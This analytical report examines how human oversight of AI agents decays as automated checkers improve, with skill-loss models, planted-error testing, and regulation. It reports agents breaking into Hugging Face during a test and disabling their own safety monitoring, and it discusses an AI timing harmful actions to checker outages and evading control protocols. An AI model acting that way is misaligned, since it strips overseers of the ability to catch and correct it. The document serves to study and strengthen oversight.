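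Reactor risk models can draw on much more data than models of AI oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has collected results from plants and experiments in 27 tables, 20 of which cover how particular factors affect human performance. Forecasters have only a handful of studies of people who oversee AI, so they should try a range of curves for how oversight changes and see how much the risk estimate depends on the choice.

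### When a better checker leaves weaker people

The curves for attention and workload take the quality of the automated check as given. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) ask what happens to human skill when that check improves. They model an organisation that looks for one kind of error with an automated checker. The checker sometimes stops working, and people then have to find the errors without it.

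Their model starts with the evidence available about each item. Some evidence is there for anybody, such as the result of an elementary test. Human skill adds more, and so does the checker while it works. Gan and Gan call the amount of evidence precision and assume that the three sources add up:

total precision = baseline evidence + human skill + automated checker

The square root of total precision gives the sensitivity index d′, a standard measure in signal detection theory. It describes how far apart faulty and sound items look to whoever is checking, in standard deviations. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound items, then

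share of errors detected = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one of their examples, baseline evidence contributes 0.25, skill 2.46 and the checker 6.25. The total is 8.96, so d′ is 2.99 and the organisation detects 91.1% of errors. Without the checker the total is 2.71, d′ is 1.65 and detection drops to 50.0%.

Extra skill raises detection less when there is already plenty of evidence. In this example, one more unit of skill would raise detection by 11 percentage points during an outage but by only about 2 points while the checker works. If the checker contributed 16 instead of 6.25, the same unit of skill would add about a tenth of a point while the checker worked.

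Skill also has to be maintained:

next period's skill = surviving skill + new practice and training

In the numerical illustration, 15% of skill disappears each period. The organisation can slow or reverse this by paying for training, or by letting people do some routine work by hand, which is slower than using the machine. It chooses the mix that minimises the total cost of maintaining skill and of missed errors over time. When the checker improves, the last bit of practice no longer prevents enough errors to justify its cost, so the organisation cuts it.

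The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and the outages, and they take into account the full harm from missed errors. An organisation that bears only part of that harm lets skill fall much further. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and detects 23% of errors instead of 50% when an outage begins.

The result depends on a better checker reducing the number of errors that an extra unit of human skill prevents. This condition always holds in the model if the organisation accepts false alarms on more than 2.28% of sound items. With a stricter limit, it still holds if the checker and the baseline evidence together detect at least half of the errors. It can fail when the limit is strict and detection is poor, because the evidence then seldom reaches the level needed to object. A better checker brings more cases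 close to that level, which can make human skill more valuable.

Coding agents may be near this boundary. Users of Claude Code refuse 3% of permission prompts, so they can't be refusing much more than 3% of the safe ones, and may be refusing less than 2.28%. The condition probably still holds, because Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands on its own. But the model also assumes that people and the automated check provide separate evidence. That may not hold if only an expert can understand a tool's warnings, and a better tool could then make expertise more valuable.

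Gan and Gan compare three checkers in a simulation. In each case the checker has been working for a long time before the outage begins:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
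| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation misses very few errors in normal operation. When that checker fails, people detect only 21.5% of errors, not far above the 12.6% that people without specific training would find. Retraining starts at once, and after ten periods the organisation is only about 6 percentage points behind the one with the weakest checker.

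These outcomes are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the rate of skill loss, the costs and the pattern of outages for illustration. The closest real observation they cite is the inconclusive study of Polish doctors.

Even with outages included, the organisation misses fewer errors on average with the best checker (8.8%) than with the weakest (15.0%). During outages it misses more with the best checker (41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the weakest), but the checker is unavailable only 20% of the time.

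A static forecast, which assumes that people keep the skill they had with the weakest checker, would have predicted that the best checker would cut average misses to roughly 4.7%. The loss of skill cancels about 40% of the expected improvement, so f in Evans's formula is about −0.4. A forecaster interested in total errors could make a moderate correction for this, but one worried about a disaster during an outage would get even the direction of the effect wrong by assuming that skill stays constant.

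The length of each outage matters, as well as the total time the checker is out. In the simulation, an outage lasts about eight periods on average and a working spell about 33. A checker that failed at random in one period out of five would be out for about the same share of the time, but managers would have equally strong reason to maintain skill in every period. With long working spells, the first unit of skill is worth less than half as much while the checker works as it is during an outage. Managers therefore have the least reason to train people while the checker works, which is when training could still be finished before the next outage.

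### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation that promises to retrain people after a failure still has to get through the period before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan work out how much skill it needs at the start to do that.

Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 throughout an outage. Skill falls by 10% each period, and new training first helps four periods after the outage begins. The skill already available has to cover the first decision and the next three:

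| Skill at the start | One period later | Two periods later | Three periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

Skill declines three times before training helps, so the organisation needs to start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372 times the required skill, a reserve of about 37%. The reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took twelve periods to help, the organisation would need to start with 1/0.9¹¹, or about 3.2 times the requirement.

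The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already due to join. If they added 0.1 each period from the first period, they would exactly replace the loss, and a starting level of 1 would be enough. A short outage also needs a smaller reserve, and working by hand during the outage may keep people in practice. An organisation that can safely postpone its decisions may need no reserve.

The organisation needs 8.31 units of skill to detect 90% of errors without the checker at a 5% false-alarm rate. That is more than three times what it has with the middle checker. It would need about 11.4 units if it also had to cover the four-period delay with 10% loss.

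Accepting more false alarms is an easier way to get through an outage. With the best checker, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6% without any additional skill. People would have to delay four times as much sound work, which may be tolerable for a few days but not for a year.

Managers who minimise average costs won't necessarily keep people's skill at detecting errors above a minimum standard. Gan and Gan tested a rule that people must always be able to detect at least half of the errors without the checker. The rule added no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already had enough skill to meet it. With the best checker, it raised the organisation's costs by about 15%.

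### Skill that matters only when AI fails

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a related choice but assumes that the AI system does the job better than the worker when it functions. Involving her at those times lowers output, so her skill helps production only when the AI fails. The firm decides how much of the work to route through her, which the paper calls engagement.

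Her skill fades when the AI does the work, and grows when she stays involved and sometimes has to manage without it. Her skill stays constant when

engagement = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the probability that the AI fails, γ is how fast skill fades and φ is how fast the worker learns. As failures become rarer, the required engagement rises towards 100%. A firm whose workers cannot leave has the opposite incentive, because it has less reason to keep a fallback when the AI is more reliable.

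Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, puts illustrative numbers into this formula. In software development, with an AI that fails 30% of the time, people would need to be engaged in 75% of the work to keep their skill. In radiology, with a failure rate of 10%, they would need to be engaged in 92% of it. Bauer uses different speeds of learning and forgetting for the two occupations, but the failure rate accounts for most of the gap. If the AI in the software example failed 10% of the time instead of 30%, the required engagement would rise to about 90%.

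These high percentages assume that people learn from the AI's failures. Singh and colleagues also give a more general formula that allows for other ways of learning. If people can learn by working alongside a functioning AI, without needing it to fail, the required engagement becomes γ / (φ + γ), which does not depend on reliability and is about 47% with Bauer's software figures. The customer-service agents still worked faster when their AI system broke down, which suggests that such learning is possible. A forecaster should measure how people learn before assuming that reliable AI must erode their skill.

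Workers who can change jobs may prefer a firm that lets them build skill, so firms have a reason to keep them involved even when no failure is likely. This reason is strongest for workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, whereas a firm that only wants a fallback involves its least skilled workers most. But a rival can hire workers after another firm has trained them. In one of the paper's examples, the firm that builds no skill earns slightly more per worker than the firm that does.

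The two models make different predictions about an AI tool that gets better at its job but fails just as often. Gan and Gan expect the organisation to keep less human skill, because people add less to what the tool already finds. Singh and colleagues expect no change if workers cannot leave, and more engagement if firms compete for them. Which model fits depends on whether people contribute useful evidence while the AI works. Reviewing an agent's code alongside an automated check is closer to Gan and Gan's case, while taking over remotely from a stuck driverless car is closer to Singh and colleagues' case.

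### How to measure the inputs

It is hard to estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch from ordinary records, because these contain only the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes in one year, 20 of them harmful, and reviewers catch 12. The next year the agents make 2,000 changes, 40 of them harmful, and busier reviewers again catch 12. The log shows 12 caught errors in both years, but missed errors have risen from 8 to 28. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for review that loses its value under heavy volume, which can happen long before a visible failure.

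Planted errors solve this problem because the tester knows how many there are. Gan and Gan propose that an organisation choose the kind of error it worries about, plant examples in work that experts have already verified, and mix them with sound items. Each comparison then supplies one input to the model:

| Test | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Untrained people without the checker | Baseline evidence |
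| Reviewers without the checker | Baseline evidence plus human skill |
| Reviewers with the checker | Total precision in normal work |
| The checker alone | What the checker could contribute |
| The same reviewers months later, without the checker | How fast skill fades or grows |

In the example with the middle checker, reviewers score 8.96 with it and 2.71 without it, so it adds 6.25. If the checker also scores 6.25 alone, people are making full use of it. If they gained only 3 from it, they would be either finding the same things as the checker or deferring to it instead of adding their own judgement. A fall in the checker's own score would reveal a decline that nobody had noticed.

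*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also recommends planted faults. Its indicator for competence is how many faults reviewers catch without help, and its indicator for vigilance is how their catch rate changes over time. The vigilance indicator reflects everyday attention only if the faults appear in reviewers' normal work, because a reviewer who knows she is being tested will probably examine every item.

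The tests also have to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Anthropic reports that its testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, but not how many safe ones they refused. If they refused 3% of safe commands, as users do in ordinary sessions, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused 13.6% of safe commands, their d′ would be zero, meaning they could not tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

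Reporting d′ as well as the catch rate also helps forecasters apply test results to real work, where errors are far rarer than in a test with equal numbers of faulty and sound items. Research on rare targets suggests that when errors are rare, people mainly demand stronger evidence before they object, while their ability to tell good from bad, which d′ measures, stays much the same. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about 25% if she became strict enough to cut her false-alarm rate to 1%. Her d′ would not have changed, so a forecaster could use it to work out the lower catch rate.

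Even a rough answer requires a large test. With 100 faulty and 100 sound items, the standard error is about 0.8 on a reviewer's score of 2.71. She would lose about 0.37 in one period without practice, which is too little to detect with a single test. If 25 reviewers each took the full test twice, the standard error of the average change would still be about 0.23. Waiting several periods between tests makes the loss larger and easier to detect.

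Scores could fall for reasons other than the checker, so Gan and Gan suggest giving it to different teams in a random order and testing all the teams before and after. The teams still waiting for the checker would show what happens without it. The researchers could also randomly assign extra training to find out whether it replaces the practice that the checker takes away.

Planted errors measure only whether people find the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Regular tests may also keep people more alert, particularly if they learn what they missed. That may be good for safety, but the results would then overstate how well untested teams find errors.

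### An AI that chooses when to fail

Both models treat AI failures as accidents. Gan and Gan assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, although a single software update could both disable the checker and introduce new faults. Their averages imply that if errors were about 2.7 times as common during outages, the organisation would miss as large a share with the best checker as with the weakest. (This assumes that managers did not respond by keeping more skill.)

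A misaligned AI that timed its harmful actions would be a much more serious problem. With the best checker, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors on average, but 78.5% at the start of an outage that follows a long working spell. An AI that could recognise that moment could act when the miss rate was 78.5%, so a forecaster should use the highest miss rate the AI could find and exploit rather than the average.

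A minimum standard of detection protects better against an AI that times its errors than a low average miss rate does, because the minimum applies at every moment. If people could always detect half of the errors the standard covers, an AI could not push the miss rate for those errors above 50% by waiting for an outage. But Gan and Gan acknowledge that an AI could choose a kind of error that the standard does not cover, make many attempts, or produce more output than people can inspect.

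The same weakness affects AI control, which aims to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. In some control protocols, a weaker but trusted model chooses which outputs people audit. Gan and Gan point out that these protocols assume an audit will reveal an attack. If auditors lose skill, the protocol becomes less safe even if the trusted model and the number of audits stay the same. To detect 99% of attempts during an outage at a 5% false-alarm rate, the organisation would need 15.5 units of skill, more than six times what it has with the middle checker.

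The models also leave out several things that matter for accidents. Gan and Gan measure whether people recognise an error, not how fast they work, so their model would miss the problem at the insurer whose clerks keep every skill but can handle only a fifth of the claims. They do not model automation bias during checking, although their tests would reveal it. They also assume that people with enough practice could recognise the error.

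Neither model covers what people do after they catch an AI system causing harm on purpose. If they catch 99% of harmful attempts but only block each one and let the system continue, the system has about a 63% chance of getting at least one of 100 independent attempts through. If they shut it down the first time they catch it, that chance falls to 1%, because its first attempt has to succeed.

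## When does adaptation make AI safer?

Adaptation makes AI safer when people notice failures, deal with their causes and keep doing so after the initial alarm fades. People often lose trust in a machine that makes mistakes, sometimes more than the mistakes justify. But they can react only to mistakes they see, so some regulators require regular practice instead of relying on people to stay wary.

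### Losing trust after a mistake

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that it often starts when people see the algorithm make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, based on the students' old applications. Beforehand, some saw a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions.

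Across all five studies, 83% of the people who could compare both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one.

This loss of trust cost people money, because they gave up the better forecaster. Distrust makes AI safer only if people check more carefully or switch to something safer. A programmer who catches her agent deleting a file may start reading its commands again, which would help. But she may instead do the work by hand and, if she is out of practice, make worse mistakes than the agent.

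*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a modest average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the context and was changing quickly. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), samples from the US Military Academy and the general public both failed to follow correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. People can therefore rely on AI too little as well as too much.

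Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how strongly people react to mistakes. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The last column gives what that chance would be worth on average if the tool kept failing at the same rate:

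| Mistakes in ten diagrams | Average bid (cents) | Value of the chance (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 45 |
| 3 | 24 | 35 |
| 5 | 21 | 25 |

More mistakes did make people more cautious, but bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. People bid far too little for the best tool and about the right amount for the worst. (They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have bid less because they doubted their own ability.)

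### Mistakes nobody sees

Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* that obvious mistakes put people off algorithms more than equally wrong mistakes that are harder to spot. One of their experiments used a large language model. People also avoided a human adviser who made an obvious mistake, so the reaction is not specific to machines. The participants saw every mistake and then a summary of how often the tool had failed. Most people who use AI at work get no such summary.

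Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference. One likely reason is that the two kinds of failure were equally easy to notice in their experiment.

If people react only to the mistakes they notice, careless checking can make an AI agent look more reliable. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes a month and its reviewer notices eight. If her attention slips and she notices only two, the agent will seem to make a quarter as many mistakes, and she will see even less reason to check.

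Distrust can also fade because developers design products to overcome it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers even slightly. Users can correct an AI agent at almost any point, so they may forgive its mistakes more easily than those of a fixed statistical model. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments and found that attempts to reduce aversion work on average, though the effect is small. These methods help when an algorithm deserves more trust, but they might also increase trust in one that doesn't deserve it.

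### Rules that keep people in practice

Reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep their licences active, according to *Conditions of licenses* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to normal duties. Gan and Gan add that operators take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

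The shifts alone would not be enough to prepare an operator for emergencies. The NRC, which regulates American reactors, counts an operator as active if she fills a shift-crew position that requires a licence, so she could work the minimum number of shifts during three months in which nothing went wrong. The yearly exercises let her practise handling emergencies she may never have seen, and the test checks whether she can still do the job.

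A regulator can also weaken or drop such a rule. The shift rule was in force in July 2026, but Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reports that an order from President Trump gave the commission until 23 November to overhaul its rules as a whole.

Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This rule keeps them practised at handling the aircraft near the ground. It probably does less for the thinking skills that gave pilots the most trouble in Casner's simulator study.

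In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted a rise in errors when pilots flew by hand, and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal flights and training. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends similar practice for people who work with AI. It claims that pilots "must regularly fly without autopilot", but the FAA's advice did not require this.

Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General audited the FAA. Gan and Gan report that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation could still fly well by hand. It also could not easily find out how often they flew manually. Without that information, the FAA could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice.

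The advice itself was probably sound. In a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a landing approach by hand. Pilots with more recent practice may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that long experience does not make up for a lack of recent practice.

Organisations can also add people to check the work, though they may not add them where they are most needed. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 60% more papers in 2025 than in 2024. It more than doubled its reviewers in the first year that it required authors to review other people's papers. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32%, so each handled about 14 papers instead of 12.

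### What changed after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from each other.

OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

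OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of this isolated environment. A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also now requires a written, evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and a review both before staff can use the model and before its release.

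Cutting off the internet limits what an agent can reach even if nobody is paying attention, so the protection should not fade as staff get used to it. The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated monitor gives the order, and noticing the problem could take much longer. The reviews depend on people reading the evidence carefully, which could become as routine as approving an agent's commands.

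It is too early to tell whether these changes have made incidents rarer. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, but most dated from May or June. A few months with few published incidents could therefore mean only that reports have not come out yet. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

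OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, welcome this but point out that neither company has promised to let evaluators test whether staff understand the work AI does for them.

Governments have taken longer to act. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. These steps may put pressure on the companies, but they have had no visible effect on safety yet.

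Existing laws may also not cover what happened. Bodkin and colleagues note that the models in the summer's incidents had not been released to the public, so rules that apply only after public release would not cover those incidents. New York's new AI safety law takes effect in January 2027, but it is not a response to the break-in, because the state passed it earlier.

OpenAI lost about eleven days of work on its best models to the September pause. It will lose more time to its new restrictions in the long run, because researchers have to work without live internet access and wait for reviews. Unless a regulator makes the restrictions binding, OpenAI can relax them if a competitor gets ahead.

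### Slowing people down and rotating staff

Mitchell and colleagues propose adding deliberate friction to make people stop and think before they accept an AI system's suggestions. A user might have to write down her own answer first, choose among several options, or state the assumption behind her approval. They do not test these ideas in the paper.

Evidence from similar measures suggests that a delay alone does little. Approval prompts already interrupt people, yet most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command. In visual search experiments, forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets. Having users write down their own answer first is more promising, because they do part of the task themselves and get some practice.

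Doing a task by hand before using AI also takes time. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand and 5 minutes with AI. A user who did every task by hand first would save no time. If she did this for one task in ten, the average would be 8 minutes per task, and she would still keep 88% of the time saved.

Friction stops working when people learn to get past it without thinking, for example by pasting in the same explanation every time. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. A developer who adds friction could therefore lose customers to one who doesn't.

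Rotating staff could help them stay attentive and keep their skills. People could take turns supervising agents, which should help because attention fades with time on task. They could also alternate between doing a task with AI and without it, though it is less clear that this protects skill. Doctors at the Polish colonoscopy centres were already alternating between days with AI and days without it, and their unaided detection rate still fell, though perhaps for other reasons.

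Each change of staff also takes time, because the new reviewer has to find out what the agents have been doing. A 15-minute handover every two hours would take up an eighth of a reviewer's day. Managers who are short of staff may start to skip handovers or leave reviewers on longer. Planted errors could show whether rotation is still working, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could also use such monitoring to judge workers' performance. Reviewers who know that their employer measures how long they take can leave a request open for longer.

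### Can researchers explain what their AI wrote?

Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to check whether researchers at AI companies understand the work they have accepted from AI. The auditors would choose an experiment or a piece of software and question the people responsible at short notice, for up to about 90 minutes. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one of them would have to explain each important part. If they failed, the company could not release anything that depended on that work until they had corrected the problem.

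To show why this is needed, the paper examines code reviews in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for code with signs of AI use and by 54% for other code. Regular contributors submitted nearly three times as much code over the same period, so reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, spread over much more code. Open-source projects may also differ from work inside AI companies.

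A modest number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If researchers don't understand a share p of their projects, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one such project is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a company's researchers do not understand 10% of its projects, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those projects. At 5%, the same chance would require 45 audits. But the audits would still miss most of these projects. In a company with 1,000 projects, for example, 22 audits would find about two of the 100 that researchers did not understand. The rest would go ahead unless the company responded by looking more widely.

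The paper estimates that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the company's. This excludes the time needed to train the auditors and give them access. No company has yet run such a trial. Audits could change behaviour even in projects that nobody audits. There is some evidence for this from a 1996 experiment, in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias.

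Audits could become weaker if researchers studied just before the meeting, if auditors depended on the company for income, or if the company pressed for easier questions when a release was due. Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving short notice, using independent auditors and eventually making audits a legal requirement. They don't expect researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody can yet do that reliably. A team could therefore pass even if its model was misaligned.

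### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and are aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even if the duties had applied, they would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the duties cover high-risk uses, such as some hiring systems, and not a company's internal tests of its own models.

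Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they have. An employer might train its overseers once and describe them as competent years later, after their skills had faded and the AI had changed. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to do it, which creates an illusion of control.

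The cost will depend on how strictly regulators interpret "competence". A short course would be cheap but do little to maintain skill. If overseers had to practise without AI for as many hours as reactor operators must work on shift, they would spend at least 56 hours every three months practising, or about 11% of a full-time job. A yearly test without AI would take much less time and would show which overseers needed the practice.

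## Does human oversight matter once AI outmatches its overseers?

Regular practice, planted errors and audits all depend on a competent, attentive person being able to catch a harmful action. An AI system far more capable than its overseers might get past even that person, and paying attention would probably do little against it. But people's behaviour still affects whether they ever put such a system into use, which is a reason for forecasters not to concentrate on AI's capability and alignment and mostly ignore changes in human behaviour.

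### The capability objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it in a way that threatens human survival.

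*The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), an essay co-written by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligent system will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would then be lethal. Its example for the first step is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Anyone whose job was to check the system's moves would have become useless in that year, even though their own skill had not declined.

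Reviewer carelessness can matter less to a forecast when AI is more capable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions by today's agents and a careless one catches 30%. Carelessness then raises the share missed from 20% to 70%, so three and a half times as many harmful actions get through. Against a far more capable system, the attentive reviewer might catch 2% and the careless one 1%. Carelessness then raises the share missed only from 98% to 99%, which hardly changes the forecast.

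The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with the book that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but criticises the book for leaving other assumptions undefended. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lists what happens before anyone builds superhuman AI as an open question. Human oversight matters most in that period, when an attentive reviewer can still tell a bad action from a good one.

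### What people decide beforehand

The overall risk has two parts:

risk = chance that people put a misaligned system that outmatches them into use × chance of catastrophe if they do

The capability objection is about the second part. Suppose the first part is 20% and the second is 90%, which multiply to a total of 18%. If better reviewing cut the second part to 88%, the total would be 17.6%. If more cautious decisions about what to build and deploy halved the first part, the total would fall to 9%.

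Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that these decisions matter, since they want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Their own case also relies on a prediction about human behaviour. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website, they imagine an international project whose AI fails its safety test three times. They expect people to go ahead the fourth time despite their doubts, because another delay would be more embarrassing. They base this on the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters, but two disasters can't show how often people give in to such pressure. Still, if the prediction is right, a forecast that ignores human behaviour will miss one of the causes of the catastrophe.

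Sceptics could reply that only political behaviour matters, and that it makes no difference whether a programmer reads her AI agent's commands. This is a better version of the objection, but everyday checking also affects the larger decisions. A committee deciding whether to launch or stop a system relies on what staff have noticed. If nobody has read the code or looked closely at the test results, the committee may not find out that it has a reason to stop.

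Staff at AI companies are already reading less code. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These individual remarks and companies' own figures don't measure how many errors people miss, but they come from the companies most likely to build a system that outmatches people.

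It is also unclear when oversight would stop working. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reject a wait-and-see approach because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. For the same reason, it would be unwise to give up careful checking early just because it is expected to fail eventually. They think there may be warning shots, but that people can use them only if they prepare now. An organisation that has stopped checking would struggle to recognise one.

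### Can machines do the watching?

The second objection is that people can get worse at checking without much harm, because machines are taking over the checking as well and a tired person would add little to their work. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more of the planted commands than the human testers did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, in which AI systems searched software for security flaws without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws, produced accepted repairs for 68% of those and discovered 18 real flaws nobody had known about, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

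The main reply is that a monitor can have the same blind spots as the system it monitors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses a formula that Eckhardt and Lee developed for conventional software. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a flaw in a given situation, and t the chance that the monitor misses it. Then

share of situations in which a flaw escapes = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

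The covariance is positive if the situations in which the builder tends to make flaws are also those in which the monitor tends to miss them. Suppose 90% of situations are easy and 10% are hard:

| | Builder makes a flaw | Monitor misses it | Flaw escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy situations | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hard situations | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| All situations | 2.9% | 10.5% | 1.2% |

Multiplying the average flaw rate by the monitor's average miss rate would predict that flaws escape in 0.3% of situations, but the true figure is four times as high. The monitor would miss 10.5% of flaws in a test that spread them evenly over all situations, but 43% of the flaws the builder actually makes, because most of those are in hard situations.

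AI systems make similar mistakes partly because they learn from similar data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same kinds of error. The paper also cites research showing that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A second copy of the same model is therefore about the least independent monitor a company could choose. Yet a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, describes having to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read the output of another. He adds that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code".

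People share blind spots with each other too. In one study, people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming her own view is also no longer an independent check. The better remedy may therefore be a different kind of machine. Models with different training can help, and so can conventional tools that apply fixed rules or prove that code has a particular property. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* accepts that such tools can supply the independence people were supposed to provide, for the types of fault the tools cover.

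This works less well for misalignment, because no fixed rule describes every way a system could pursue the wrong aim. A monitor trained similarly to the agent may have similar aims and therefore overlook the agent's harmful actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* leaves people to decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for the results, and stop it when all the automated checks may have failed together. The idea that AI systems fail together when they build, defend and test the same software is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured all three roles at once.

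Tasks such as deciding whether to shut a system down take people much less time than reading every command, so machine monitoring could free them to do those tasks well. But someone who makes that decision once a year gets very little practice, and may know only what other AI systems have told her about the system.

### Could an AI talk its overseers round?

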